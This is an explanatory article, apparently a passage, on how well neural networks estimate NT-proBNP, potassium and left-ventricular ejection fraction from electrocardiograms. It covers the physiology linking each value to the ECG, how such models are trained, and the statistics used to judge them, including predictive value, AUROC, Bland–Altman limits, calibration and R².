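# How reliably AI can estimate blood tests and heart-imaging measurements from an electrocardiogram

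## What an electrocardiogram records and what the models estimate from it

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard ECG lasts ten seconds and shows this activity as twelve traces, called leads. Doctors have used ECGs for more than a century, mainly to diagnose abnormal rhythms and heart attacks. The test is cheap, almost every clinic has a machine, and the result is ready within minutes.

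Blood tests and heart imaging take longer than an ECG. A blood test needs someone to draw a sample and a laboratory to process it. An ultrasound scan of the heart, or echocardiogram, needs a trained operator, and UK guidance allows up to six weeks for one in many patients with suspected heart failure. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable settings, to estimate the blood result or the ultrasound measurement from an ECG. The practical question is whether such an estimate can replace the real measurement, or at least identify the people who need the real test soonest.

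### The tracing

Heart muscle contracts when a wave of electrical change, called depolarisation, spreads through it. The cells then return to their resting state, a process called repolarisation. While one region has depolarised and its neighbour has not, the two form an electrical dipole. The dipole drives current through the surrounding body fluids, and electrodes on the skin pick up the changing voltage (Palanchuk, *ECG for laboratory values*, 2026).

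Each lead is a view of the heart's electrical activity from a particular angle, rather than a physical wire. The six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) come from electrodes on the arms and legs, and the six chest leads (V1 to V6) come from electrodes at different positions across the chest. Lead II measures the voltage between the right arm and the left leg. Single-lead monitors often use it because it tends to show every wave clearly.

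Each heartbeat produces the same sequence of waves. The small P wave appears as the atria, the two upper chambers, depolarise. The tall, narrow QRS complex follows as the ventricles, the main pumping chambers, depolarise, which takes roughly 80 to 100 milliseconds in a healthy adult. The broader T wave appears as the ventricles repolarise. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, so it covers the ventricles' whole electrical cycle. The distance from one QRS complex to the next gives the heart rate.

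Doctors read an ECG by comparing these shapes and intervals with known patterns, and the software in ECG machines applies similar rules. Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026), in *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, note that this software can use only the features and rules programmed into it. A neural network works directly from the voltages and can combine small differences spread over several leads. But its input is still only voltage over time, so any figure it gives for a blood volume or the concentration of a substance is an inference.

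### Three quantities and their cut-offs

Left-ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF) is the percentage of the blood in the left ventricle that the heart pumps out in one beat:

LVEF = (volume when full − volume after contraction) ÷ volume when full × 100

A ventricle that holds 120 ml when full and 50 ml after contracting has an LVEF of 58%. The operator usually gets these volumes by tracing the inner wall of the ventricle in two ultrasound views. Two operators will not trace it identically, and their disagreement probably grows as image quality falls, according to *Left Ventricular Apical Long-Axis Length and Ejection Fraction*. The same paper identifies magnetic resonance imaging as the reference standard for the volumes. *Methodological discordance between apical four-chamber and biplane Simpson's method* notes that a modest shift in measured LVEF can change a patient's diagnosis or eligibility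 for a device.

Two LVEF cut-offs recur in the ECG literature. An LVEF of 40% or below has long defined "heart failure with reduced ejection fraction". Cardiac Rhythm News' *ESC 2026* (2026) reports that certain patients qualify for an implanted defibrillator to prevent sudden death if their LVEF is 35% or below despite the best drug treatment.

The 40% cut-off is changing. In June 2026 the main American, European and world heart societies issued a joint definition of heart failure that drops fixed LVEF thresholds. Mills and Singh explain in *Top Things to Know* (2026) that such thresholds took too little account of differences by sex, age, ethnicity and imaging method. An American guideline based on the definition is due in late 2027, according to ACC's *Updated Global Definition of HF Aims to Improve Prevention, Diagnosis and Treatment* (2026). The European Society of Cardiology kept a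 threshold but raised it in August 2026, redefining reduced ejection fraction as an LVEF below 50% on the grounds that patients between 41% and 49% benefit from similar treatments (ESC, 2026). Existing models keep the cut-off they were trained on. "Low ejection fraction" in a paper can therefore mean a cut-off of 35%, 40% or 50%, and a model that does well at 35% may miss many patients whom European doctors now count as having reduced function.

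The blood marker NT-proBNP comes from a precursor molecule that heart muscle produces under strain. The precursor splits into an active hormone, BNP, and an inactive fragment, NT-proBNP. Laboratories prefer to measure NT-proBNP because it lasts longer in the blood than BNP and is stable at room temperature, as Riccardi and Pagnesi note in *Refining the diagnosis of acute heart failure in the elderly* (2024). Doctors use it mostly to rule out heart failure. In a patient who arrives at hospital short of breath, a level below 300 pg/mL makes acute heart failure unlikely.

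For suspected heart failure outside that emergency setting, NICE, which writes guidance for the health service in England, recommends specialist assessment and an ultrasound within two weeks if the result is above 2,000 ng/L (the same number in pg/mL), and within six weeks if it is from 400 to 2,000. A result below 400 makes the diagnosis less likely. The European outpatient cut-off in 2021 was 125 pg/mL, according to the table in *Improvement initiatives in the diagnostic process of heart failure*. A lower cut-off misses fewer patients but sends more healthy people for scans.

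Besides heart failure, NICE lists kidney, lung and liver disease and sepsis among the causes of a high NT-proBNP level, while obesity and several common heart drugs can reduce it. The level also does not distinguish heart failure with a low LVEF from heart failure with a normal one, so even an accurate estimate of NT-proBNP would leave the LVEF unknown.

High and low potassium are both dangerous, and the danger can be immediate. North Bristol NHS Trust gives the normal range in serum, the liquid part of clotted blood, as 3.5 to 5.3 mmol/L. The UK guideline *Treatment of Acute Hyperkalaemia in Adults* (Alfonzo, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) defines hyperkalaemia, or high potassium, as 5.5 mmol/L or above, and severe hyperkalaemia as 6.5 mmol/L or above, when the risk of cardiac arrest justifies emergency treatment. Failing kidneys are the most common cause. Drugs for heart failure also contribute,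 so people who take them need repeated blood tests.

The usual measurement comes from a laboratory sample, but in an emergency Alfonzo and colleagues recommend using a bedside blood gas analyser while waiting for the laboratory result. Where a ward has an analyser, an ECG estimate would save little time. It is more likely to help where there is no analyser, such as in an ambulance or a patient's home.

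### How a model is made

Building one of these models requires many old ECGs and, for the same patients, measurements that doctors ordered at about the same time. Palanchuk, in a bachelor's thesis at the University of Oldenburg, works through the whole procedure for NT-proBNP using records from a Boston hospital.

The first step is to pair each ECG with a blood test result. For each ECG, Palanchuk took the NT-proBNP result closest in time, provided it fell within three hours before or after the recording, and used no blood result twice. Widening this window yields more pairs but makes it more likely that the patient's blood had changed substantially between the test and the ECG, which matters more for potassium than for a marker that changes more slowly.

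The pairs then go into three sets, here 90% for training, 5% for checks during development and 5% for the final test. All of a patient's recordings have to go into the same set. One person's ECGs resemble each other, so if some were in the training set and others in the test set, a network could score well by recognizing patients, without learning anything about NT-proBNP.

Next, the recordings need a common format. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz describe the usual steps in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (2026): filter out slow drift from breathing and interference from the mains supply, put the leads in a fixed order, and convert every tracing to the same number of samples per second. The result is a grid with one row per lead and one column per sample. Ten seconds at 250 samples per second gives 12 rows of 2,500 voltages. Palanchuk used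 less data, cutting each recording into four 2.5-second pieces at 100 samples per second.

In the most common design, a convolutional network, small filters slide over the grid. Siontis, Noseworthy and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography in cardiovascular disease management* that a filter can combine neighbouring instants within one lead, several leads at one instant, or both. (Palanchuk's network uses another design, which carries information forward along the sequence, but it is trained in the same way.) Before training, the settings are random, so the first outputs are worthless. The loss function measures how far each output lies from the laboratory value, and the training program adjusts every setting slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this over the whole training set many times; Palanchuk made 20 passes. Nobody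 specifies that the network should use the T wave or the QT interval, which is the method's strength but also makes it hard to say afterwards what the output depends on.

Finally, the researcher freezes the settings and runs the network on the test patients. Only this last result is evidence of how well the network will work on new patients, and only for new patients from the same hospital.

The builder must also choose between a regression model, which estimates a number such as 850 pg/mL, and a classification model, which gives a score for whether the value lies above or below a cut-off. Palanchuk built both. With twelve leads, the regression model's estimates of NT-proBNP were off by 514 pg/mL on average, even though Palanchuk had removed all values above 3,000 to make the task easier. That average error is larger than the 300 and 400 pg/mL cut-offs, although errors at low concentrations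 may well be smaller. The classifier for levels of at least 300 pg/mL ranked patients fairly well. A model can be good enough to sort people into "probably high" and "probably low" and still be useless as a substitute for the laboratory's figure. Numerical estimates also need their own measures of accuracy, such as limits of agreement (the range expected to hold about 95% of the errors), and they tend to shrink toward the mean, so that high values come out too low and low values too high.

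Some models use other patient data as well as the ECG. The first model for low ejection fraction and the first for hyperkalaemia, both from 2019, used the ECG alone. Palanchuk's network also received 33 other inputs, including age, sex, weight, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. NT-proBNP rises with age, so some of the network's accuracy may come from these other inputs rather than the ECG. Training the same model without the ECG and comparing the two would show how much the ECG adds.

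One of the 33 items is the time between the ECG and the blood test, which does not exist for a patient who has had no blood test. Others record whether a vital sign was missing, as it was for more than half of the test recordings. Because the vital signs came from emergency department files, a missing value may partly indicate where the hospital treated the patient. A model that uses only the ECG has fewer such indirect clues, and it can run wherever there is an ECG machine.

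### Scoring a yes-or-no answer

Suppose a model screens 1,000 people for an LVEF of 40% or below, and an ultrasound then shows which of them have it. The counts are invented.

| | LVEF 40% or below | LVEF above 40% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Model clears | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%.

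A doctor with a flagged patient needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the chance that the flag is right. Here it is 40 of 135, or 30%, so about seven in ten flags are false even though the test's sensitivity and specificity both sound respectable. The negative predictive value, the chance that a cleared patient is truly free of the condition, is 855 of 865, or 99%. It is this high partly because 95% of the people tested didn't have the condition.

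Predictive value depends on prevalence, the share of those tested who have the condition:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The proportion of alarms that are correct depends strongly on how common high potassium is in the group being tested. Alfonzo and colleagues cite a large study that found potassium above 5.5 mmol/L in 0.49% of the general population and 4.2% of people with chronic kidney disease. With the hypothetical 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 26% of a test's alarms would be correct in the kidney patients, compared with about 4% in the general population.

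High prevalence makes negative results less reliable. In Palanchuk's test set, 79% of the recordings came from patients with an NT-proBNP of 300 or more, presumably because doctors order the test for people they already suspect have heart failure. At that prevalence, the same hypothetical test would be right about only about 55% of the patients it cleared, so it couldn't be used to rule anything out.

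The same arithmetic applies to laboratory tests. In *Machine learning to optimize the diagnostic performance of natriuretic peptides*, the actual NT-proBNP blood test, with a cutoff of 300 pg/mL, detected 95% of acute heart failure cases in patients under 50 and 98.4% in patients aged 80 and over. Yet its negative predictive value was 98.9% in the younger group and only 88.7% in the older group. The published figures imply that about one in six of the younger patients had acute heart failure, compared with about six in ten of the older patients.

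A classifier gives each patient a score and flags those above a chosen threshold, so its sensitivity and specificity also depend on that threshold. A lower threshold catches more patients with the condition but produces more false alarms. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

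Palanchuk's twelve-lead classifier reached an AUROC of 0.876, and a version using only lead II reached 0.849. Given one ECG segment from a patient whose NT-proBNP was at least 300 and one from a patient below 300, the twelve-lead model scores the first higher about seven times in eight. A doctor has to interpret one patient's score rather than compare two patients, and the meaning of that score depends on the threshold and on how common the condition is in that clinic, which the AUROC doesn't take into account.

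## Why the heart's electrical signal could reveal a blood value or pumping function

An ECG can be linked to a blood value or LVEF in three ways. The quantity may itself change the heart's electrical activity, as potassium does. A disease may change both the ECG and the quantity, which is the main link for NT-proBNP and LVEF. Or the ECG may reveal little more than what kind of person the patient is, and people of that kind tend to have a high or a low value. A model that relies on any of these links can achieve a good AUROC on a hospital's stored records. However, how well it performs when a patient's value changes overnight, or when a hospital with different patients adopts it, depends on which link it uses.

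### Direct cause: potassium

About 98% of the body's potassium is inside cells. The small amount outside largely sets the voltage across the membrane of a resting heart muscle cell, normally about −90 millivolts (mV). The Nernst equation gives the voltage at which the electrical pull on potassium ions balances their tendency to diffuse out of the cell. At body temperature it is:

E = 61.5 mV × log₁₀(potassium outside ÷ potassium inside)

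With typical potassium concentrations of 4 mmol/L outside the cell and 140 mmol/L inside, potassium's equilibrium voltage, E, is −95 mV. Doubling the outside concentration to 8 mmol/L raises E to −76 mV. The cell's resting voltage roughly follows E, so a few extra mmol/L of potassium in the blood bring the cell much closer to the threshold at which it fires.

Hunter and Bailey (2019) explain in *Hyperkalemia* that, up to about 8 mmol/L, extra potassium makes the sodium channels that start each beat open more readily, and the wave of depolarisation travels slightly faster. The potassium also strengthens the currents that end the beat, so the cells repolarise sooner and closer together. Because a large mass of muscle repolarises at nearly the same time, the T wave becomes tall and pointed.

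At higher potassium concentrations, the effect on conduction reverses. Sodium channels need a strongly negative resting voltage to recover between beats, so many remain shut in a cell that stays partly depolarised. The electrical wave slows, the ventricles take longer to depolarise, and the QRS complex widens. The P wave shrinks early because atrial muscle is the most sensitive to potassium, according to *Transient Left Bundle Branch Block in the Setting of Hyperkalemia*. Eventually the QRS complex and T wave merge into a smooth "sine wave", and at around 14 mmol/L cells may not fire.

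Many patients don't follow this sequence. Varga, Kálmán and colleagues (2019), in *ECG alterations suggestive of hyperkalemia in normokalemic versus hyperkalemic patients*, had two emergency physicians read ECGs without knowing the potassium results. Among 38 patients above 7.0 mmol/L, 32% had a wide QRS complex, only 18% had peaked T waves, and 29% had no suggestive change. Of the 170 patients with normal potassium, 24% had at least one suggestive change. Between 6.0 and 7.0 mmol/L, the signs were not significantly more common than in patients with normal potassium. *Severe Hyperkalemia* cites earlier work in which 50% to 64% of patients at 6.5 mmol/L or above had no sign, and a few patients above 10 mmol/L had normal ECGs.

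As potassium rises, conduction first speeds up and then slows, so at some raised concentration it returns to its normal speed and the width of the QRS complex does not reveal the excess. Other salts in the blood also affect conduction. King, Entz and colleagues (2021), in *The conduction velocity-potassium relationship in the heart*, kept guinea-pig hearts alive outside the body and varied the potassium supplied to them. With the standard solution, conduction was faster at 6.4 mmol/L than at 4.6, and slower at 10. When they raised sodium and calcium together, the slowing at 10 mmol/L disappeared. If human hearts behave similarly, two patients with the same dangerous potassium level can have quite different ECGs.

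Existing heart disease, drugs, conduction faults and the timing of the disturbance also affect the classic signs, according to Kaur, Gill and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Potassium Abnormality Detection and Estimation*. A T wave that has doubled in height may still look ordinary if it started out small. Sometimes the blood result is wrong. *Chronic hyperkalemia in non-dialysis CKD* notes that leaving a tourniquet on too long or keeping a sample cold can raise the potassium in the tube, in which case the ECG looks normal because the patient's potassium is normal.

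A network may still do better than a physician, because it doesn't have to decide whether a T wave counts as "peaked". But a single ECG doesn't include the patient's sodium, calcium or usual T-wave height. Even when a blood value directly affects the ECG, a model may not rely on that effect. In the study by Varga and colleagues, 30% of the patients with high potassium had chronic kidney disease, compared with 9% of those with normal potassium. The patients with high potassium were also about ten years older and nearly three times as likely to have heart failure. A network trained on such patients could score well partly by detecting signs of age and heart disease.

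### Shared cause: NT-proBNP and LVEF

NT-proBNP has no comparable effect on the heart's electricity. It is an inert by-product, so adding it to the blood should leave the ECG unchanged. The connection runs through the wall of the ventricle, whose cells release the precursor when wall stress rises. For a roughly spherical chamber:

Wall stress ≈ (pressure × radius) ÷ (2 × wall thickness)

A failing left ventricle often enlarges and fills at a higher pressure, and both increase the stress on its wall. NT-proBNP therefore rises with the severity of the dysfunction, as *Current Understanding of Circulating Biomarkers in Pulmonary Hypertension* describes. Palanchuk also favours a shared cause as the explanation for the link with the ECG, though a network's accuracy alone cannot confirm it.

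The same damage changes the ECG. A thickened ventricle has more muscle and lies closer to the chest wall, so it produces a taller QRS complex and takes longer to activate. Scar from a heart attack generates no current and forces the wave to travel around it, which distorts the QRS complex. Scar also doesn't contract, so LVEF falls. High pressure stretches the atria, which changes the P wave and raises the risk of atrial fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm of the upper chambers.

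In left bundle branch block, the fast pathway into the left ventricle fails, so the electrical wave has to spread slowly through ordinary muscle. The QRS complex widens and the walls contract at different times, so the electrical fault can itself reduce LVEF. But some people with this block have a normal LVEF, and some weak hearts produce an almost normal ECG.

Other conditions can hide the signs. *Hyperkalemia masking left ventricular hypertrophy in electrocardiogram* reports a patient with kidney failure whose high potassium appears to have flattened the tall QRS complexes that a thickened ventricle normally produces. Age may have a similar effect. In *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026), a model's accuracy fell with age for most of the abnormalities it looked for. The paper attributes this to the conduction delays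 and atrial fibrillation that accumulate in older people, which is plausible but untested. For reduced pumping function, however, the AUROC was higher in patients aged 50 to 64 (0.94) than in those under 50 (0.91).

NT-proBNP is harder to estimate than the state of the ventricle because its level also depends on age, kidney function and body weight. *N‐terminal pro‐B‐type natriuretic peptide for prediction of ventricular arrhythmias* found that, in 490 patients, each of these predicted the level independently of LVEF. To account for such effects, a 2023 European consensus advises doctors to raise the diagnostic threshold by 15% to 35% for reduced kidney function, depending on severity, and by 50% to 100% for atrial fibrillation, depending on heart rate, according to *Cardiac Overload and Heart Failure Risk by NT-proBNP Levels in Older Adults*. For obesity, *From Primary to Tertiary Care*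 recommends lowering the threshold by up to half.

In people with obesity, NT-proBNP can stay low despite heart failure. Fat around the heart presses on it from outside, so the pressure within can rise without stretching the wall much. *The natriuretic peptide blind spot in obesity-related heart failure* cites 157 patients who had NT-proBNP below 125 ng/L even though pressure measurements confirmed they had heart failure.

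Atrial fibrillation is easy to recognize on an ECG, so a network can correctly raise its estimate of NT-proBNP when it is present. Jones, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *NT-proBNP testing for heart failure diagnosis in people with atrial fibrillation*, examined the records of 155,347 people tested in English general practice. Among those who did not receive a heart failure diagnosis within six months, the median NT-proBNP was 724 pg/mL with atrial fibrillation and 111 pg/mL without it. But the middle half of those with atrial fibrillation ranged from 245 to 1,535 pg/mL, so recognizing the condition still leaves a wide range of possible values. The blood test itself also separated people with and without heart failure less well when they had atrial fibrillation, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.88 in everyone else, and even a perfect estimate of NT-proBNP from an ECG would have the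 same weakness.

Kidney function and body fat affect the ECG less. Suppose two patients have equally stretched hearts and nearly identical ECGs, but one has failing kidneys and therefore a much higher NT-proBNP. A network trained to minimise squared error will give both patients an estimate near the average for people with such ECGs. The estimate will be too low for the patient with failing kidneys and too high for the other, which is one source of shrinkage toward the mean. A larger training set would not solve this, because the missing information isn't in the recording. Adding a kidney blood test to the inputs would help, but it would require taking blood from the patient.

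The ECG is also limited as a guide to blood levels because they can change faster than it does. Half of the NT-proBNP in the blood disappears in about two hours, according to *Perioperative NT-proBNP in Lung Cancer Surgery*, but scar is permanent and an enlarged ventricle takes weeks or months to shrink. When treatment relieves the stretch, the NT-proBNP level can therefore fall while much of the ECG stays the same.

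### Association through the kind of patient

An ECG also contains a good deal of demographic information about the patient. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (2025) compared ten networks, which distinguished men from women with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.93. Anything that differs between the sexes is therefore partly predictable from an ECG, whether or not it affects the heart.

Haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, is normally lower in women than in men. As an invented example, suppose it is below some cut-off in 60% of women and 30% of men. Among 100 women and 100 men, a model that flags every woman and no men catches 60 of the 90 low values and correctly clears 70 of the other 110 people. Its AUROC is 0.65, although it uses only sex and no measurement of the blood. In a maternity clinic its AUROC would be 0.5, because it would flag every patient. If one woman bled until her haemoglobin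 fell from 13 to 8 g/dL, the model's output for her would not change.

Models can also use signs in the electrocardiogram that are only indirectly related to the value they estimate. Blood loss speeds up the heart, for example, but so do pain, fever and anxiety. Creatinine, a waste product that accumulates when the kidneys fail, is higher on average in older people and in people with long-standing high blood pressure, which thickens the ventricle. Failing kidneys can also raise potassium, so a creatinine estimate may draw partly on potassium's direct effect on the heart's electrical signal. But in acute kidney injury, creatinine can double within a day or two with no change in the patient's age or the thickness of the ventricle.

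High accuracy in stored records cannot show which of these explanations is right. *Abnormality prediction and forecasting of laboratory values from electrocardiogram signals* (Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) reports AUROCs above 0.75 for low haemoglobin and high creatinine, but its model also received age, sex and vital signs, and the study applied the same haemoglobin cut-off to men and women. *ECG-LabWAS* (2026) searches for associations between a single-lead ECG and a wide range of laboratory results, and shortlists 33. Such a search can find correlations without showing what causes them. However, the study includes two rather different populations. Its main group was 18% Asian and 41% White, compared with 3.5% and 65% in its Boston records. A correlation that depends on the mix of patients is more likely to weaken between groups like these than one that depends on the physics of the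 heart.

### What interpretability work shows

Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG*, predict low LVEF from the ECG alone in two stages, which makes it easier to work out what the prediction depends on. A network first gives each ECG a score between 0 and 1 for each of 71 conventional ECG diagnoses, such as "normal ECG" or "anteroseptal myocardial infarction". A second model, built from decision trees, then combines the 71 scores into a risk of having an LVEF of 45% or below.

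They trained the second stage on 72,475 ECGs paired with ultrasound results from Columbia University's hospital in New York, then tested the complete system on other patients from the same hospital and on 16,017 patients from a Boston hospital. They compared it with a published Columbia model that uses the ECG voltages directly, along with age, sex and five standard ECG measurements.

| AUROC for LVEF ≤45% | New York | Boston |
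|---|---|---|
| All 71 diagnosis scores | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Columbia model | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| "Normal ECG" score alone, reversed | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| "Incomplete left bundle branch block" score alone | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The Boston comparison is the weaker one. Zhou and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the Columbia model's inputs, and a language model extracted the LVEF values from discharge notes. They then kept only the cases where those values agreed with a separate set of labels, which may have removed some difficult cases.

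Passing everything through 71 named diagnoses did not reduce accuracy, so most of the information useful for this task may overlap with patterns that cardiologists already name. The "normal ECG" score, which measures how far an ECG departs from normal, achieves much of the full model's accuracy without any training on LVEF. Heart damage that lowers LVEF also tends to make the ECG abnormal, which could explain this result, but an abnormal ECG is hardly specific to low LVEF.

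The results also make it unlikely that the framework mainly detects age or sex. A model that did only that would have an AUROC near 0.5 among patients of the same sex and similar age. In the New York test, the AUROC was 0.90 in women, 0.87 in men, and between 0.87 and 0.90 in each of four age bands.

The names of the diagnoses don't fully explain what the scores measure, though. At the usual threshold, the first network would diagnose incomplete left bundle branch block in only 8 of the 5,442 New York test patients, while 962 had a low LVEF. The score for this block was useful for LVEF at a threshold of 0.00035, compared with 0.163 for the diagnosis itself. Zhou and colleagues interpret these tiny scores as early deviations too slight for a diagnosis. That may be right, but such low scores could also reflect something else that happens to accompany the block in the training data. The team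 ranked the 71 scores by influence using SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among its inputs. This explains how the second stage combines the scores, but not how the first stage produced them from the voltages.

Even a correctly identified ECG pattern can have more than one possible cause. *Transient Left Bundle Branch Block in the Setting of Hyperkalemia* describes a patient in whom high potassium temporarily caused left bundle branch block. An LVEF model that relies on signs of this block could flag such a patient for a weak heart when the urgent problem is high potassium.

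For networks that work directly from the voltages, researchers often use saliency maps, which colour the parts of an ECG that most affect the output. A map can expose an obvious fault, such as a model that depends on the flat stretch at the end of a recording, but it doesn't show whether the height, slope or timing of a wave matters. A counterfactual goes further by altering the ECG until the output changes. In an example from *ExECG* (2026), the alteration raised a model's estimated probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.0005 to 0.77. Some of the changes were recognizable signs of atrial fibrillation, but the wave heights also varied in ways that the condition doesn't explain.

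Doctors know what atrial fibrillation looks like on an ECG, so they can spot irrelevant changes. They have no comparable reference pattern for creatinine or NT-proBNP. For potassium, a map that highlights the T wave could reflect a direct effect on repolarisation, or it could reflect a network detecting thickened ventricles in kidney patients, which also alter the T wave. Repeated ECGs from the same patient can help distinguish these explanations, because potassium can fall within hours during dialysis while the ventricle stays as thick as before.

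## How an estimate is compared with a laboratory or imaging measurement

Suppose four patients have NT-proBNP levels of 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 pg/mL, and a model estimates 120, 140, 180 and 260. The model ranks the patients correctly, so its AUROC is 1 for any cut-off that divides their true levels into two groups. Each estimate equals 100 plus a tenth of the true level, so the correlation between estimated and true levels is also 1. Yet the patient with a level of 1,600 has an estimate of 260, and acute heart failure is unlikely at levels below 300 pg/mL.

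AUROC uses only the order of the estimates. The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely a plot of the estimates against the measurements follows a straight line, and it equals 1 if the points all lie on any rising line. Neither shows whether an estimate equals the measurement. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes that correlation can be close to 1 when agreement is poor, and advises against using it in place of agreement statistics.

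Some ECG studies still rely on correlation. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography Detects B-Type Natriuretic Peptide*, trained a network on twelve-lead ECGs alone and compared its estimates with laboratory values using scatter plots and correlation. For NT-proBNP, the correlation was 0.69 at the Taipei hospital that supplied the training data and 0.73 at a second hospital. A doctor who receives an estimate of 900 pg/mL can't tell from either correlation how far the true level might be from 900.

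### Measures of agreement

Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the estimate and the reference measurement, regardless of direction. The four invented patients have gaps of 80, 260, 620 and 1,340 pg/mL, so the mean absolute error is 575 pg/mL. This average is easy to understand because it is in the same units as the measurement, but it doesn't show whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low, or how large the largest errors are.

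Bland–Altman analysis, which dates from 1983, keeps the direction. For each patient, the researcher subtracts the reference measurement from the estimate, then calculates the mean and standard deviation of these differences:

Limits of agreement = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

About 95% of differences should lie between the two limits. For example, *Fully automated artificial intelligence–based echocardiographic analysis substantially reduces workflow time* compares LVEF readings by ultrasound software with reference readings in 40 patients. The mean difference was zero and the standard deviation was 5.29 percentage points, so the limits were ±10.4 points. When the software gives 45%, the reference reading could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 55%, even though the mean absolute error was only 3.5 points.

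*Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, a systematic review, found that 85% of agreement studies used this method. It also sets out the assumptions: the differences should follow a roughly normal distribution, and their mean and spread should stay the same from low values to high ones. To check this, the researcher plots each difference against the average of the two measurements. If the estimates vary less than the true values, the plot slopes downwards, because low values come out too high and high values too low. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* explains that such a trend appears whenever the two measures have different variances. In symbols, with E for the estimate and T for the reference measurement:

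Covariance of (E − T) and (E + T)/2 = (variance of E − variance of T) ÷ 2

Passing–Bablok regression shows the same problem by fitting a line to a graph of estimate against reference. The line's slope is a median of the slopes between every pair of patients, adjusted so that the result doesn't depend on which measurement goes on which axis. Unlike ordinary regression, the method allows for error in both measurements, and a few extreme patients have little influence on the result. Perfect agreement gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. In the invented example, the slope is 0.1 and the intercept is 100.

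Calibration is checked by grouping patients by their estimates instead of their true values. If a model is well calibrated, patients with estimates near 1,000 pg/mL have laboratory values that average about 1,000, and one in five patients with an estimated risk of 20% has the condition. Poor calibration is often easy to correct. In the invented example, subtracting 100 from each estimate and multiplying the result by ten makes every estimate exact. *Deep learning to predict left ventricular hypertrophy from the electrocardiogram* uses a second, simpler model to recalibrate a network's estimates of heart-muscle mass. But recalibration can't add information that the estimates lack.

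Some networks also produce an expected error for each patient, which needs calibration too. von Bachmann, Gedon and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating regression and probabilistic methods for ECG-based electrolyte prediction*, trained five such networks to estimate potassium from the ECG alone, using records from emergency departments in Stockholm. As they excluded more of the patients with the largest expected errors, the mean absolute error among the rest fell steadily, so the expected errors were informative. But the expected errors were not well calibrated, and they could not be used to identify recordings that the team had partly blanked out. A display reading "potassium 4.2 ± 0.4" could therefore mislead readers about how far to trust the number.

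### Comparison with a simple guess

Mean absolute error depends on how much the patients differ from one another. If everyone has nearly the same calcium level, a program that gives the average for every patient will have a small error without looking at an ECG. R² compares a model with that program:

R² = 1 − (model's mean squared error ÷ variance of the true values)

R² compares a model's mean squared error with the variance of the reference values, which is the mean squared error of always guessing their average. An R² of 1 means the estimates are perfect, 0 means they are no better than that guess, and a negative value means they are worse. *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI* reports an R² of −0.45 for ultrasound software on one group of contrast-enhanced videos. The software gave an LVEF between 50% and 70% regardless of the reference value.

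In the Stockholm study, the network explained more of the variation in potassium than in calcium, even though its mean absolute error was smaller for calcium (0.088 mmol/L) than for potassium (0.285 mmol/L). The variance of calcium was only 0.016, and the network's mean squared error was 0.015, which gives an R² of about 0.06. For potassium, the network reduced the squared error from 0.220 to 0.152, an R² of about 0.31. Von Bachmann and colleagues point out that the network mostly gave the average for calcium.

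The team also tested simpler methods on potassium, such as linear regression and random forests. These did hardly better than predicting the average potassium for every patient, yet their mean absolute errors were only about 0.34 mmol/L. The network's error of 0.285 is about 0.06 lower. The team considers its result superior to the errors of 0.50 and 0.53 in two earlier papers, but those papers studied other patients. If potassium varied more among those patients, the same network would have had larger errors on them.

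Comparing a network's estimates with predictions from age and sex is a harder test than comparing them with the average, since an ECG reveals a good deal about a person's age and sex. Neyazi, Bremer and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Predicting NT-proBNP as a marker for Myocardial Stress from the ECG*, using 8,256 people from a general-population study in Hamburg. Using only the ECG, their network reached an R² of 0.26, compared with 0.07 for a linear regression on age and sex. The network's mean absolute error was 83 pg/mL, compared with 111 pg/mL for the regression.

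The R² comparison is good evidence that the ECG contributed more than age and sex. The gap in absolute error is weaker evidence. NT-proBNP averaged 144 pg/mL with a standard deviation of 385, so a few people had very high levels. Ordinary linear regression minimises squared error, so those few people raise its estimates for everyone else. A model of age and sex built to minimise absolute error would probably have had an error closer to 83 pg/mL.

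### Why estimates shrink toward the mean

Training a network to minimize squared error moves its estimate for a given ECG toward the average true value among patients with that ECG, because that average gives the smallest mean squared error.

The total variance of the true values then has two parts, the variance between the group averages and the variance that remains within groups. If the network has learned the averages correctly, the first part is the variance of its estimates and the second is its mean squared error:

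Variance of true values = variance of estimates + mean squared error

Dividing by the variance of the true values and rearranging gives:

Variance of estimates = R² × variance of true values

With Hamburg's R² of 0.26, an ideally trained network's estimates would have 26% of the variance of the true values, or about half their standard deviation.

The same reasoning shows what happens to a patient with an unusual value. Within each group the errors average zero, so the covariance between estimates and true values equals the variance of the estimates. The slope of a regression line that predicts the estimate from the true value is that covariance divided by the variance of the true values, which is R² again:

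Average estimate − mean = R² × (true value − mean)

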